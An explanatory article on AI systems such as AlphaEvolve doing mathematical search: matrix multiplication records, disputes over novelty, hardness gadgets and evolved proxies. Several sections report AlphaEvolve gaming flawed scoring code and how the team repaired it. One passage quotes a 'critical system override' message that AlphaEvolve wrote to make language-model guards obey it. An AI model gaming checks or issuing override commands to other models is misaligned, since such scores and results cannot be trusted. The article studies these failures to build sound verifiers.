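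Some schemes work only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Fewer multiplications may be enough there, because an unwanted term that appears twice cancels out, whereas with ordinary numbers it would remain and make the answer wrong. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that specialized in matrix multiplication, found a modulo 2 scheme with 47 multiplications.

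Other schemes assume that the entries commute, meaning that xy = yx. Shmuel Winograd published one with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's algorithm. It relies on the product

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

The two middle terms are the ones needed, provided that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. The first term involves only a row of A and the last only a column of B, so the method can compute them once and reuse them. That takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the combined products. Abraham Waksman reduced the total from 48 to 46 in 1970 with a method that divides by 2, and Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the need for division.

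These methods work when the entries are numbers but fail when they are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never swap the order, so either can multiply large matrices by splitting them into blocks, splitting the blocks again, and so on. For two 4,096×4,096 matrices, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each of six rounds of splitting reduces the total by about 12%.

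Novikov and colleagues write that improving on 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years, for any number system like the rational or complex numbers. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* criticizes this wording as confusing because a reader could think nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. A footnote in the white paper does acknowledge the methods that cannot handle blocks. These methods were not secret either. *Matrix multiplication update*, a blog post written when 49 was still the record, mentions Winograd's "little-known" method, which uses 48.

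Kaporin's result is a more serious problem for the claim. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4×4 matrices. In a paper published in November 2024, Kaporin solves the Brent equations numerically over the complex numbers and announces a scheme of the same kind with 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge Kaporin's result in a footnote.

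| Scheme | Year | Multiplications | Works for | Works on blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | Entries that commute | No |
| Strassen applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Any numbers | Yes |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | Entries that commute and can be halved | No |
| Rosowski | 2019 | 46 | Entries that commute | No |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
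| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | Any numbers that can be halved | Yes |

The 4×4 scheme is one of 14 improvements that Novikov and colleagues report for different matrix sizes. Another reduced the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix from 93 multiplications to 90. The 14 are not all separate discoveries, because multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix amounts to two 4×4 multiplications, so the new record of 96 for that size follows from the 4×4 scheme's 48.

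### Equivalence up to a change of variables

Two schemes with different coefficients may be the same scheme up to a change of variables. A scheme for multiplying A and B can be applied instead to U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW, where U, V and W are any invertible matrices. The product is U⁻¹ABW, because V and V⁻¹ cancel, and multiplying it by U on the left and W⁻¹ on the right gives AB. The result is another correct scheme with the same number of multiplications, so any one scheme can be turned into infinitely many others.

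For 2×2 matrices, all schemes with seven multiplications are equivalent to Strassen's in this way, so one with unfamiliar coefficients would not be new. There is no such theorem for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, so mathematicians compare properties that a change of variables cannot alter. One is the rank, or number of independent rows, of the coefficient matrices in each multiplication. In AlphaEvolve's scheme, 16 of the multiplications have three matrices of rank 2 and the other 32 have three of rank 1. A scheme with a different pattern of ranks cannot be equivalent to it, and even one with the same pattern might not be.

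Dumas and colleagues used a change of variables to remove the complex numbers. They first found 32 changes of variables that only rearrange AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications. Using these symmetries, they could generate the whole scheme from two multiplications, one producing 16 of the 48 and the other producing 32. They then found a further change of variables that made those two multiplications and the symmetries rational, and published the rational scheme in June 2025, a few weeks after the announcement. They say the origin of such symmetries is still unclear, so there is not yet a good explanation of why the scheme exists, even though it has been proved to work.

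Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, independently confirmed that AlphaEvolve's scheme has a rational version. They also showed that Kaporin's scheme has no version without complex numbers and is not equivalent to AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaEvolve did not rediscover Kaporin's scheme in different coordinates.

AlphaEvolve found a new 48-multiplication scheme, the first known one that a change of variables can make rational. Dumas and colleagues produced the rational version. The original claim that AlphaEvolve was the first to reach 48 for complex matrices is wrong but still repeated. Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first complex scheme, and *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* attributes the bound of 48 to it without mentioning Kaporin.

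### Davis's doubts

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, was impressed by how few samples the system needed but doubted that the matrix result had much practical or theoretical value. One objection was that a scheme with complex coefficients could need more than 48 real multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the total could range from 50, if one of the 48 multiplications is complex, to 144, if all of them are. The rational scheme removed this objection within weeks because it needs only 48 real multiplications.

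The number of additions is a bigger obstacle. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's scheme before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's method applied twice. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the additions and other simple operations to 204. That still makes 252 operations in total, while the ordinary method needs only 112 (64 multiplications and 48 additions). The scheme can save time only when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far longer than adding them. None of the sources that develop the scheme has yet shown a faster running time, and according to the forum post, Maple generally uses the ordinary method because it makes better use of memory. Davis's doubt about the scheme's practical value has therefore not yet been answered. Davis also pointed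 out that, in theory, other algorithms need far fewer operations for extremely large matrices.

As with FunSearch, Davis complained that DeepMind had reported only the successes. The complaint applies less to matrix multiplication, where Novikov and colleagues report results for every size up to 5×5, including ties. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications. Davis also questioned whether AlphaEvolve had ever evolved code in a language other than Python. It apparently had, since DeepMind's announcement describes a change to a circuit written in Verilog, a chip-design language.

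### When "open" means that nobody has looked

No calculation can show that a result is new, so researchers rely on literature searches, expert reviewers and lists of known results. One earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, but a search that finds none may have missed it. The University of Lille hosts an online catalogue of the best known matrix multiplication schemes, but it helps only if its maintainers know about the relevant papers.

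People can mistake old results for new ones when they assume that a list of open problems accounts for every published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who tracks these problems on a website, replied that "open" on the site means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, all by other people. This literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. Weil deleted the post.

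Google DeepMind ran a more careful test in early 2026. Feng and colleagues, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave an AI agent 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the solutions that had passed an automated check by a language model, and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them solved the problem Erdős had intended, while 50 answered a trivial or mistaken reading of the question.

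The literature already contained solutions to eight of those 13 problems, which left five that appeared to be novel. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without attribution.

### Letting a model judge its own novelty

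Some systems also use a language model to check novelty. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024, proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Before running the experiments, it searches an online database of papers to decide whether each idea is new.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently tested the system and found that it labelled several well-known ideas as novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard technique that splits a batch of training examples into smaller pieces, usually to save memory. They blame the system's simple keyword searches, which can miss an idea that earlier papers describe in different words. The papers it wrote also had a median of only five references, most of them out of date.

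The test was small and covered an early version of one system. Five of the twelve proposed experiments also failed because of coding errors. Those failures were easy to see because the programs did not work. But a micro-batching experiment can run perfectly and give accurate results even though the idea is old, and recognizing that takes a better search or someone who already knows the technique.

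## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems: flaws in the scoring code

A computer can check exactly whether a matrix multiplication scheme satisfies all 4,096 of its equations. Many other mathematical problems involve areas, distances or curves that a computer can only approximate, which leaves room for mistakes in the scoring code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao; November 2025, revised December 2025) reports the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, many of them of this sort. AlphaEvolve improved a number of records, but it also kept finding ways to score well without solving the problem.

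### The problems and the results

The team took solved and unsolved problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most involve finding the best possible value of some quantity, such as the area of the largest sofa that fits around a corner. As with cap sets, a search can show that a sofa of a certain size exists, but not that a larger one is impossible. Unlike the reports that Davis criticized, the study covers every problem the team tried, even those the team attempted only briefly.

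According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other 8. In one of the improvements, it raised the record for how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team needed only a day or two, often without being experts in the field.

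The matches are weaker evidence of what the search can do. For several famous inequalities, the model produced the known answer within one or two rounds, probably because the answer was in its training data. Expert help also mattered. In a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team gave it code for a classical construction.

The team used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In "search mode", which resembles the search for matrix schemes, it evolves a program that looks for a good example of one fixed size. The program starts from the best example found so far and runs for a limited time, such as 100 seconds, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of fast trials. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve evolves a program that should produce a good example for any size, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. Good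 scores on those sizes don't show that the program works for every size, so a result from generalizer mode also needs a proof.

### When nearly equal counts as equal

Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's scoring code. One exploit involved Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Because computers round most decimals, the first version of the code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by putting many of the vertices in almost the same place.

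For example, the code might treat distances as equal if they differ by less than 0.000001. Eight vertices can form a long, extremely thin convex polygon, with four along a half-circle 0.0000001 wide and four along another such half-circle at a distance of 1, both curving outward. From any vertex, the distances to the four at the other end differ by at most 0.0000001, a tenth of the tolerance. Every vertex therefore passes, and the code reports a counterexample.

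In fact, at most two of those four distances are equal, because a circle centered on the vertex can cross the small half-circle at most twice. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, since the vertices can always move closer together.

The team fixed this by rescaling each polygon to the same overall size and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking a cluster of vertices to a tenth of its width makes the error about ten times smaller but the divisor a hundred times smaller, so the result is ten times worse. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

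The problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other had a similar weakness. Every pair of axes must be exactly 2 apart. If two axes are nearly parallel, they may come closest very far away, where rounding errors are large. Near a coordinate of 10¹⁵, for example, the numbers a computer normally uses are an eighth apart. The team therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. This could rule out a valid arrangement, but AlphaEvolve still found an arrangement of seven cylinders with a total error of about 10⁻²³. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible.

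### What happens between the sample points

The first problem the team tried involved finding a function whose graph overlaps well with shifted copies of itself. The scoring code used numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from its height at selected points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score.

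For example, the simpler function sin²(10πx) is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so code that sampled it only at those points would estimate the area under the curve between 0 and 1 as 0, when the true area is 1/2.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which have flat pieces of equal width, because a computer can add up their areas without missing anything between sample points. They used such functions for several related problems and improved the earlier bounds. This restriction excludes smooth curves, but a step function with enough steps can approximate one closely, and one of the team's best examples has 50,000 steps.

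Another problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density of a large network for each link density. Link density is the share of pairs of nodes that are linked, and triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are linked. Alexander Razborov had already worked out the exact curve of these minimums. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The scoring code joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than that under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

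The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it. A network with a link density of 1/2 can have no triangles, while one with a link density of 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 2/9, or about 0.222. At a link density of 7/12, halfway between them, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The code therefore gave credit for a network that cannot exist, based on two that can.

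The repair relies on a proof that the minimum triangle density never falls as the link density grows, and rises at most three times as fast. From the first network, the minimum at 7/12 is therefore at most 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, and from the second it is at most 0.222. The code now uses the smaller value, 0.222, which is well above the true 0.119. An estimate made this way can never be below the true minimum, and adding networks with densities near 7/12 brings it closer. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve.

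The moving sofa problem needs the same caution about what happens between time steps. It asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, and code that checked only those positions would miss a sofa that passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. For example, if no point moves more than 0.01 between two positions, a point that starts more than 0.01 from every wall cannot cross one. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve found a sofa whose area was within 0.02% of the largest possible.

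Sampling can lead to accepting an invalid result in some problems but not others. Schmeisser's conjecture, which concerns polynomials, would be false if a single point lay far enough from certain others. The team tested only some of the possible points, so it might have missed a counterexample, but it couldn't have accepted a false one this way. A sofa, however, has to stay inside the corridor at every moment, so a check of only some moments can accept one that doesn't fit.

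### What the repairs cost

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 is 0.30000000000000004, so a strict test of whether points are on the line y = 0.1x would wrongly reject (3, 0.3). A test with a tolerance would accept that point, but also points slightly off the line. With fractions, 3 × 1/10 is exactly 3/10, so a strict test would accept the point.

For a problem about how often points and lines can meet, the team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes. This kept the search from finding arrangements that cannot be drawn on such a grid. Fractions also take longer to compute with. In a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team tried both a fast checker that it called "leaky", which used ordinary arithmetic, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

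Interval arithmetic, which Tao also recommends, replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. If √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, its square lies between 1.999 and 2.003. This proves that the square is greater than 1.99, but not that it equals 2. Proving an exact equality requires a further argument that a true solution exists near the approximate one. The ranges also tend to widen over a long calculation, and tracking them takes extra time.

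Some of the study's new results still lack a proof. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found several that would beat the best known ones, with errors below 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues call these high-precision candidates and leave the proof for later, but they could use a simple argument to turn the approximate arrangement of 593 touching spheres into an exact one.

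Scoring by the worst case lowers the measured performance somewhat. In a three-dimensional version of the sofa problem, the team estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed volume is still larger than the 1.77 estimated for the better of two earlier designs.

A strict check can also fail to distinguish near misses from bad failures, which leaves the search without guidance. For the seven cylinders, the team added up the squared errors in the distances, so every small improvement counted. This made the search faster and more successful than counting how many of the 21 pairs touch, which would have given an arrangement with only tiny gaps the same score as one with only huge gaps.

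But a candidate with a small penalty can still be invalid. In a search for 65 points with no convex octagon among them, AlphaEvolve found a set with exactly one, which is the nearest possible miss but proves nothing new. A continuous penalty is therefore useful during the search, but the final result needs a stricter check. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) separates the search from the check when looking for formulas that approximate derivatives. The language model proposes only a formula's structure, ordinary code solves for the coefficients, and a calculation in exact fractions certifies selected results.

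### Language models inside the evaluator

In two side experiments, the evaluator included a cheap language model. One was a game in which AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function, and could pay to ask simple questions of a model that had been given the function. The programs evolved to phrase their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the formula. The team then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but many of the model's answers were still wrong.

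The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, each played by a language model, and a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. After trying simpler wording, AlphaEvolve wrote a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The evaluator counted the money correctly, but the program had won it by overriding the guards' rules instead of solving the puzzle.

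### From a pattern to a proof

Even when the scores are accurate, a program that scores well may not work in general. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. For n = 2025, the competition's grid size, the best solution takes 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the easy one. The team scored AlphaEvolve's programs only on grids where n is a perfect square, as 2025 is. AlphaEvolve found programs that give the best answer for those sizes, but when the team tried one of them on other sizes, the results were inconsistent.

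Testing more sizes doesn't always help. In another problem, the goal is to find a set of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, with few distinct sums and few distinct products. With primes near one billion and N around 31,600, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than the best known general rate, N^1.5. Georgiev and colleagues believe this advantage disappears for very large N, because it depends on log log N being small. No practical test would show the change, because log log N grows only from about 2.3 at N = 31,600 to 5.4 at N = 10¹⁰⁰.

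For the finite-field Kakeya problem, the team went from a pattern to a complete proof. In three dimensions, each point is a list of three numbers modulo a prime p, so there are p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the goal is to find one that is as small as possible.

AlphaEvolve worked in generalizer mode, and the evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets over many primes, relative to the size of the grid. One program built small sets for every tested prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It used quadratic residues, the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by p. At this stage, the team had no guarantee that the program would work for other primes.

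The team then gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which wrote an informal proof that the recipe works and derived a formula for the size of the set:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this is 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53, and listing the set's points also gives 53 out of 125. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. They matched, which made the proof more credible, but a flawed argument can still lead to a correct formula.

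Finally, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, translated the argument into Lean, and the proof passed Lean's check. The result therefore holds for every prime of this kind.

The new bound is only a slight improvement, since the two largest terms were already known. The method also became harder to use in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They thought the four-dimensional set was a larger improvement until they found nearly the same construction in an earlier paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. Tao says it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve drew on that paper or found the construction independently.

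Work on the related Nikodym sets led to a clearer advance. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid must have a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve made small sets by removing curved surfaces from the grid. With Deep Think's help, the team found that these sets were larger than ones chosen at random, but that removing random surfaces instead beat both methods. Tao developed this into a new result, with proofs written by people, in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025).

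### Failures and null results

AlphaEvolve did poorly on some problems in number theory, even with expert hints. In one, the aim is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums along evenly spaced positions (such as every third term, starting from the third) never go above 2 or below −2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without help and 380 with a hint, while the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. If the answer hadn't been known, researchers might have concluded from the search that much longer sequences don't exist.

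The team also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including those of Sendov, Sidorenko and Crouzeix, and found none. The simplest explanation is that the conjectures are true, but Tao suggests that AlphaEvolve may have tried only the obvious constructions, which earlier researchers had also tried without publishing their failures. The search can miss examples that exist. In a problem about closed curves, it found the circle but not the other curves known to do equally well.

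Tao still thinks such null results are worth recording, because otherwise specialists know of them only through hearsay. He expects mathematicians to routinely run such searches on new conjectures as a "sanity check", while treating a failure to find counterexamples as far from conclusive. In an update from Google DeepMind (2026), he says quick tests for counterexamples also improve mathematicians' intuition and make it easier to find rigorous proofs.

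Georgiev and colleagues discovered a mistake of their own when AlphaEvolve failed on a less famous problem. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it could not rule out some of them. They then realized that they had overlooked the consequences of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. For example, five roots that are each 1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities based on what AlphaEvolve had found, and another mathematician, Tang, has since proved both.

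## Complexity-theory gadgets checked by machine-written code

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. An exact check could take hours, which was too slow to be much help to the search, so they also had AlphaEvolve write faster checking code. Because a mistake in that code could have led to a false theorem, they used it only during the search and checked the final results with the original slow method.

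### What a gadget is

MAX-4-CUT is the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible are "cut", meaning that they run between different groups. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which most researchers expect no fast algorithm to exist. The best known approximation algorithm guarantees 85.7% of the largest possible cut, and earlier researchers proved that guaranteeing more than 98.83% is NP-hard.

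A proof of this kind translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, piece by piece. A gadget is the recipe for translating one piece. Nagda and colleagues illustrate the idea with an older gadget that replaces the condition "a or b or c" with ten conditions on at most two variables each. It uses an extra variable, z:

- a is true, b is true, c is true, z is true
- a and b are not both true, b and c are not both true, a and c are not both true
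- a is true or z is false, b is true or z is false, c is true or z is false

If at least one of a, b and c is true, the best choice of z satisfies exactly seven of the ten conditions. If all three are false, the best choice satisfies only six, so the highest number that can be satisfied shows whether the original condition holds. Anyone can confirm this by trying all 16 combinations of true and false for a, b, c and z.

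### From a finite gadget to a general theorem

The new proofs start from equations of the form x + y + z = b in arithmetic modulo k. For k = 3, a 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad shows that it is NP-hard to tell a list in which almost all the equations can hold at once from one in which only about a third can. To carry this over to MAX-3-CUT, the version with three groups, the proof replaces each equation with a small network. AlphaEvolve found networks with these properties:

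| Right-hand side of the equation | Links | Cut if the equation holds | Most cut if it fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 | 53 | 48 | 46 |
| 2 | 53 | 48 | 46 |

Suppose a list has equally many equations of each type, so that each set of three, one of each type, contributes 124 links. If almost all the equations can hold, a division can cut about 18 + 48 + 48 = 114 of these links. If only a third can hold, two of the three fail on average, and each failure reduces the cut by two links, leaving at most about 110. An algorithm that guaranteed more than 110/114, or about 96.49%, of the largest cut could distinguish these two cases, which is NP-hard by Håstad's theorem.

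This argument works for lists of any length, even though the computer only has to check networks with at most 14 nodes. In the blog post *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) call the technique "lifting" because a better finite structure strengthens the general theorem while the rest of the proof stays the same. The older theorem about admissible sets played the same role for FunSearch's cap sets.

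The MAX-4-CUT gadget is much messier. It has 19 nodes and 52,941 links, with as many as 1,429 parallel links between the same two nodes. If the equation holds, a division can always cut 49,535 links and sometimes up to 49,538. If it fails, no division cuts more than 48,681. Only a quarter of the equations can hold in a bad list, so the new limit is

(49,538 + 3 × 48,681) / (4 × 49,535) ≈ 0.987

### Which limits improved

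A lower limit is a stronger result for the two cut problems, but a higher limit is stronger for the metric traveling salesman problem. This problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places when a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The limit is how far above the shortest length an efficient algorithm's route must sometimes be.

| Problem | Earlier limit | Limit from the new gadget | Best algorithm's guarantee |
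|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.9883 | 0.987 | 0.857 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.9412 | 0.9649 | 0.836 |
| Metric traveling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 | just under 1.5 |

The MAX-3-CUT result beats the best earlier limit from a gadget, 0.9853, but it is not a record because another method had already reached 16/17, or about 0.9412. The other two results were new records, although both remain far from what the best algorithms achieve.

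In the traveling salesman proof, a satisfied equation adds 10 to the tour's length and a failed one at least 11, compared with 13 and 14 for the previous gadget. The difference is still 1, but it is now a larger share of the total. This result took the most human work, because Nagda and colleagues first had to reorganize the existing proof so that the gadget became a separate part that a computer could score.

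It is unclear how much these results needed a language model. An ordinary optimization solver took 10 hours on a heavily simplified version of the MAX-3-CUT search, which suggests that it could not have solved the full problem. But Nagda and colleagues concede that a solver might have found the simpler of their two traveling salesman gadgets. They also tried asking language models directly, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Ultra could not reproduce even a well-known gadget from a 2000 paper.

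Newer models may do better. Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, used GPT-5.6 to help choose gadgets for the traveling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. They raised the limit for this problem from 535/534 to 2639/2634. AlphaEvolve's gadgets were for a different problem, so this result doesn't show that prompting alone could match them.

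The MAX-4-CUT record may not last either. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard approximation technique. The proof could eventually lead to a limit below 0.987, but Nagda and colleagues note that the exact limit for MAX-4-CUT was unknown even assuming the conjecture.

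### Evolving a faster checker

The evaluator scores a gadget by finding the most links that any division can cut, both when the equation holds and when it fails. The simplest way is to try every division, but with 19 nodes and four groups there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. Even with three groups, a brute-force checker slowed the search significantly at 11 nodes. For two of the three MAX-3-CUT gadgets, adding nodes consistently gave better results, so the speed of the checker limited how strong the theorem could be.

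Nagda and colleagues therefore gave AlphaEvolve the brute-force code and asked it for a program that could handle as many nodes as possible in one second on average. The test networks came from 20 random models with varying amounts of built-in structure. At the sizes of the final gadgets, the evolved checkers were about 10,000 times faster than brute force.

With three groups, the gain came mainly from passing most of the calculation to a highly optimized numerical library. With four groups, the checker used branch and bound, which builds a division gradually and abandons it once it can no longer beat the best one found. Suppose the best division so far cuts 49,000 of the 52,941 links. If the placement of the first ten nodes leaves 4,000 links uncut, no placement of the other nine can cut more than 48,941 in total, so the checker can skip all 262,144 ways of placing them.

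A checker that skips too much runs even faster, so a search that rewards speed will favor it unless something catches the error. The same pressure led AlphaEvolve to exploit flaws in scoring code. The error could also make a gadget look better than it is. For example, if the checker missed the best divisions for failed equations and reported a maximum of 48,000 instead of 48,681, the limit for MAX-4-CUT would appear to be 0.977.

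To prevent this, the team compared each checker's answers with known answers on the test networks and had a separate language model judge the code. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but the team inspected the code and found that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow to supply the answers for the largest test networks, so the team took them from earlier evolved checkers. A mistake in one of those checkers could still have spread to its successors.

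The theorems don't depend on any of these safeguards, because the team checked the final gadgets again by brute force. The fast checker needed about a second for a 19-node gadget, so a check 10,000 times slower would take roughly three hours. That is practical for a few finished gadgets but not for every candidate in a search.

### A fast check for searching, a slow one for deciding

An untrusted fast checker, even one written by a language model, can guide a search if every result must also pass a trusted slow checker. A wrong candidate that the fast checker accepts wastes time, but it enters the results only if the slow checker accepts it too.

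If the fast checker wrongly gives a good gadget a low score, the gadget never reaches the slow checker, so the mistake isn't corrected. The rule therefore makes the results reliable, but the search can still miss good gadgets. If the fast checker is bad enough, every gadget that reaches the slow checker may fail.

The slow check also covers only the gadget. People wrote the rest of the proof, and the computer scientist Uri Feige found an error in an earlier version of the paper, in a part that the team had derived without AlphaEvolve. The MAX-4-CUT theorem also contains two rounded figures, 0.9349 and 0.9238, whose ratio is 0.988 rather than 0.987. The exact link counts in the appendix give 0.987, so the slip doesn't affect the result.

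### Janus: evolving the evaluators along with the programs

In science and engineering, a single check can take days. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Janus* that a computer can verify AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme in under a millisecond, while charging and discharging a battery cell 100 times takes about four days. Researchers often fit a quick-to-compute substitute, called a proxy, to a few real measurements. The search can then use the proxy thousands of times.

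A fixed proxy can fail badly when the search moves away from the proxy's training data. Liu and colleagues show this with green fluorescent protein, using a proxy trained on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved further from those sequences, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the chosen sequences fell to about 2.9.

The Janus system has a language model write the proxies as programs and keeps improving them during the search. The model can build in knowledge of the subject, such as the point at which a network becomes congested. Janus then fits each program's parameters to the real results so far. It favors proxies that rank the best candidates correctly over those with a low average error, since only the top candidates get a real evaluation.

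Each new candidate receives a provisional score from several proxies and goes into a waiting pool. Proxies whose recommendations have worked out for similar programs get more weight. Janus then chooses which candidates to evaluate for real by calculating

priority = w₁ × validity × quality + w₂ × validity × uncertainty + w₃ × novelty

Validity is the predicted probability that the candidate meets the task's constraints, and the three weights set the balance between the terms. Suppose two equally novel candidates each have a validity of 0.9, and w₁ and w₂ are both 1. One has a predicted quality of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05, so its first two terms add up to 0.765. The other has a predicted quality of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4, so its first two terms add up to 0.9. Janus evaluates the second one first, because the proxies' prediction for it is less certain and it might be much better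 than predicted.

After a real evaluation, Janus discards the provisional score. The model develops new programs only from candidates with a valid real result, so a proxy's mistake can waste an evaluation but can't lead the model to build on a bad program. This is stricter than the gadget search, where the fast checker's scores guided the evolution. Janus also sends some candidates to real evaluation without ranking them, so it may find good programs that all the proxies would have rejected.

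Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that evolved only the target programs. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Simpler search | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast charging of batteries | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
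| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1%, and Janus also finished with better programs on all five tasks. Each comparison used only three runs per method, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Evolving the proxies seems to matter, since the final improvement without it was 34% smaller on the wavelength task and 13% smaller on the network task. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as much language-model text per real evaluation, which is worthwhile only when real evaluations are resource-intensive. With a weaker model, Janus was behind the simpler search on average over the battery run but finished ahead.

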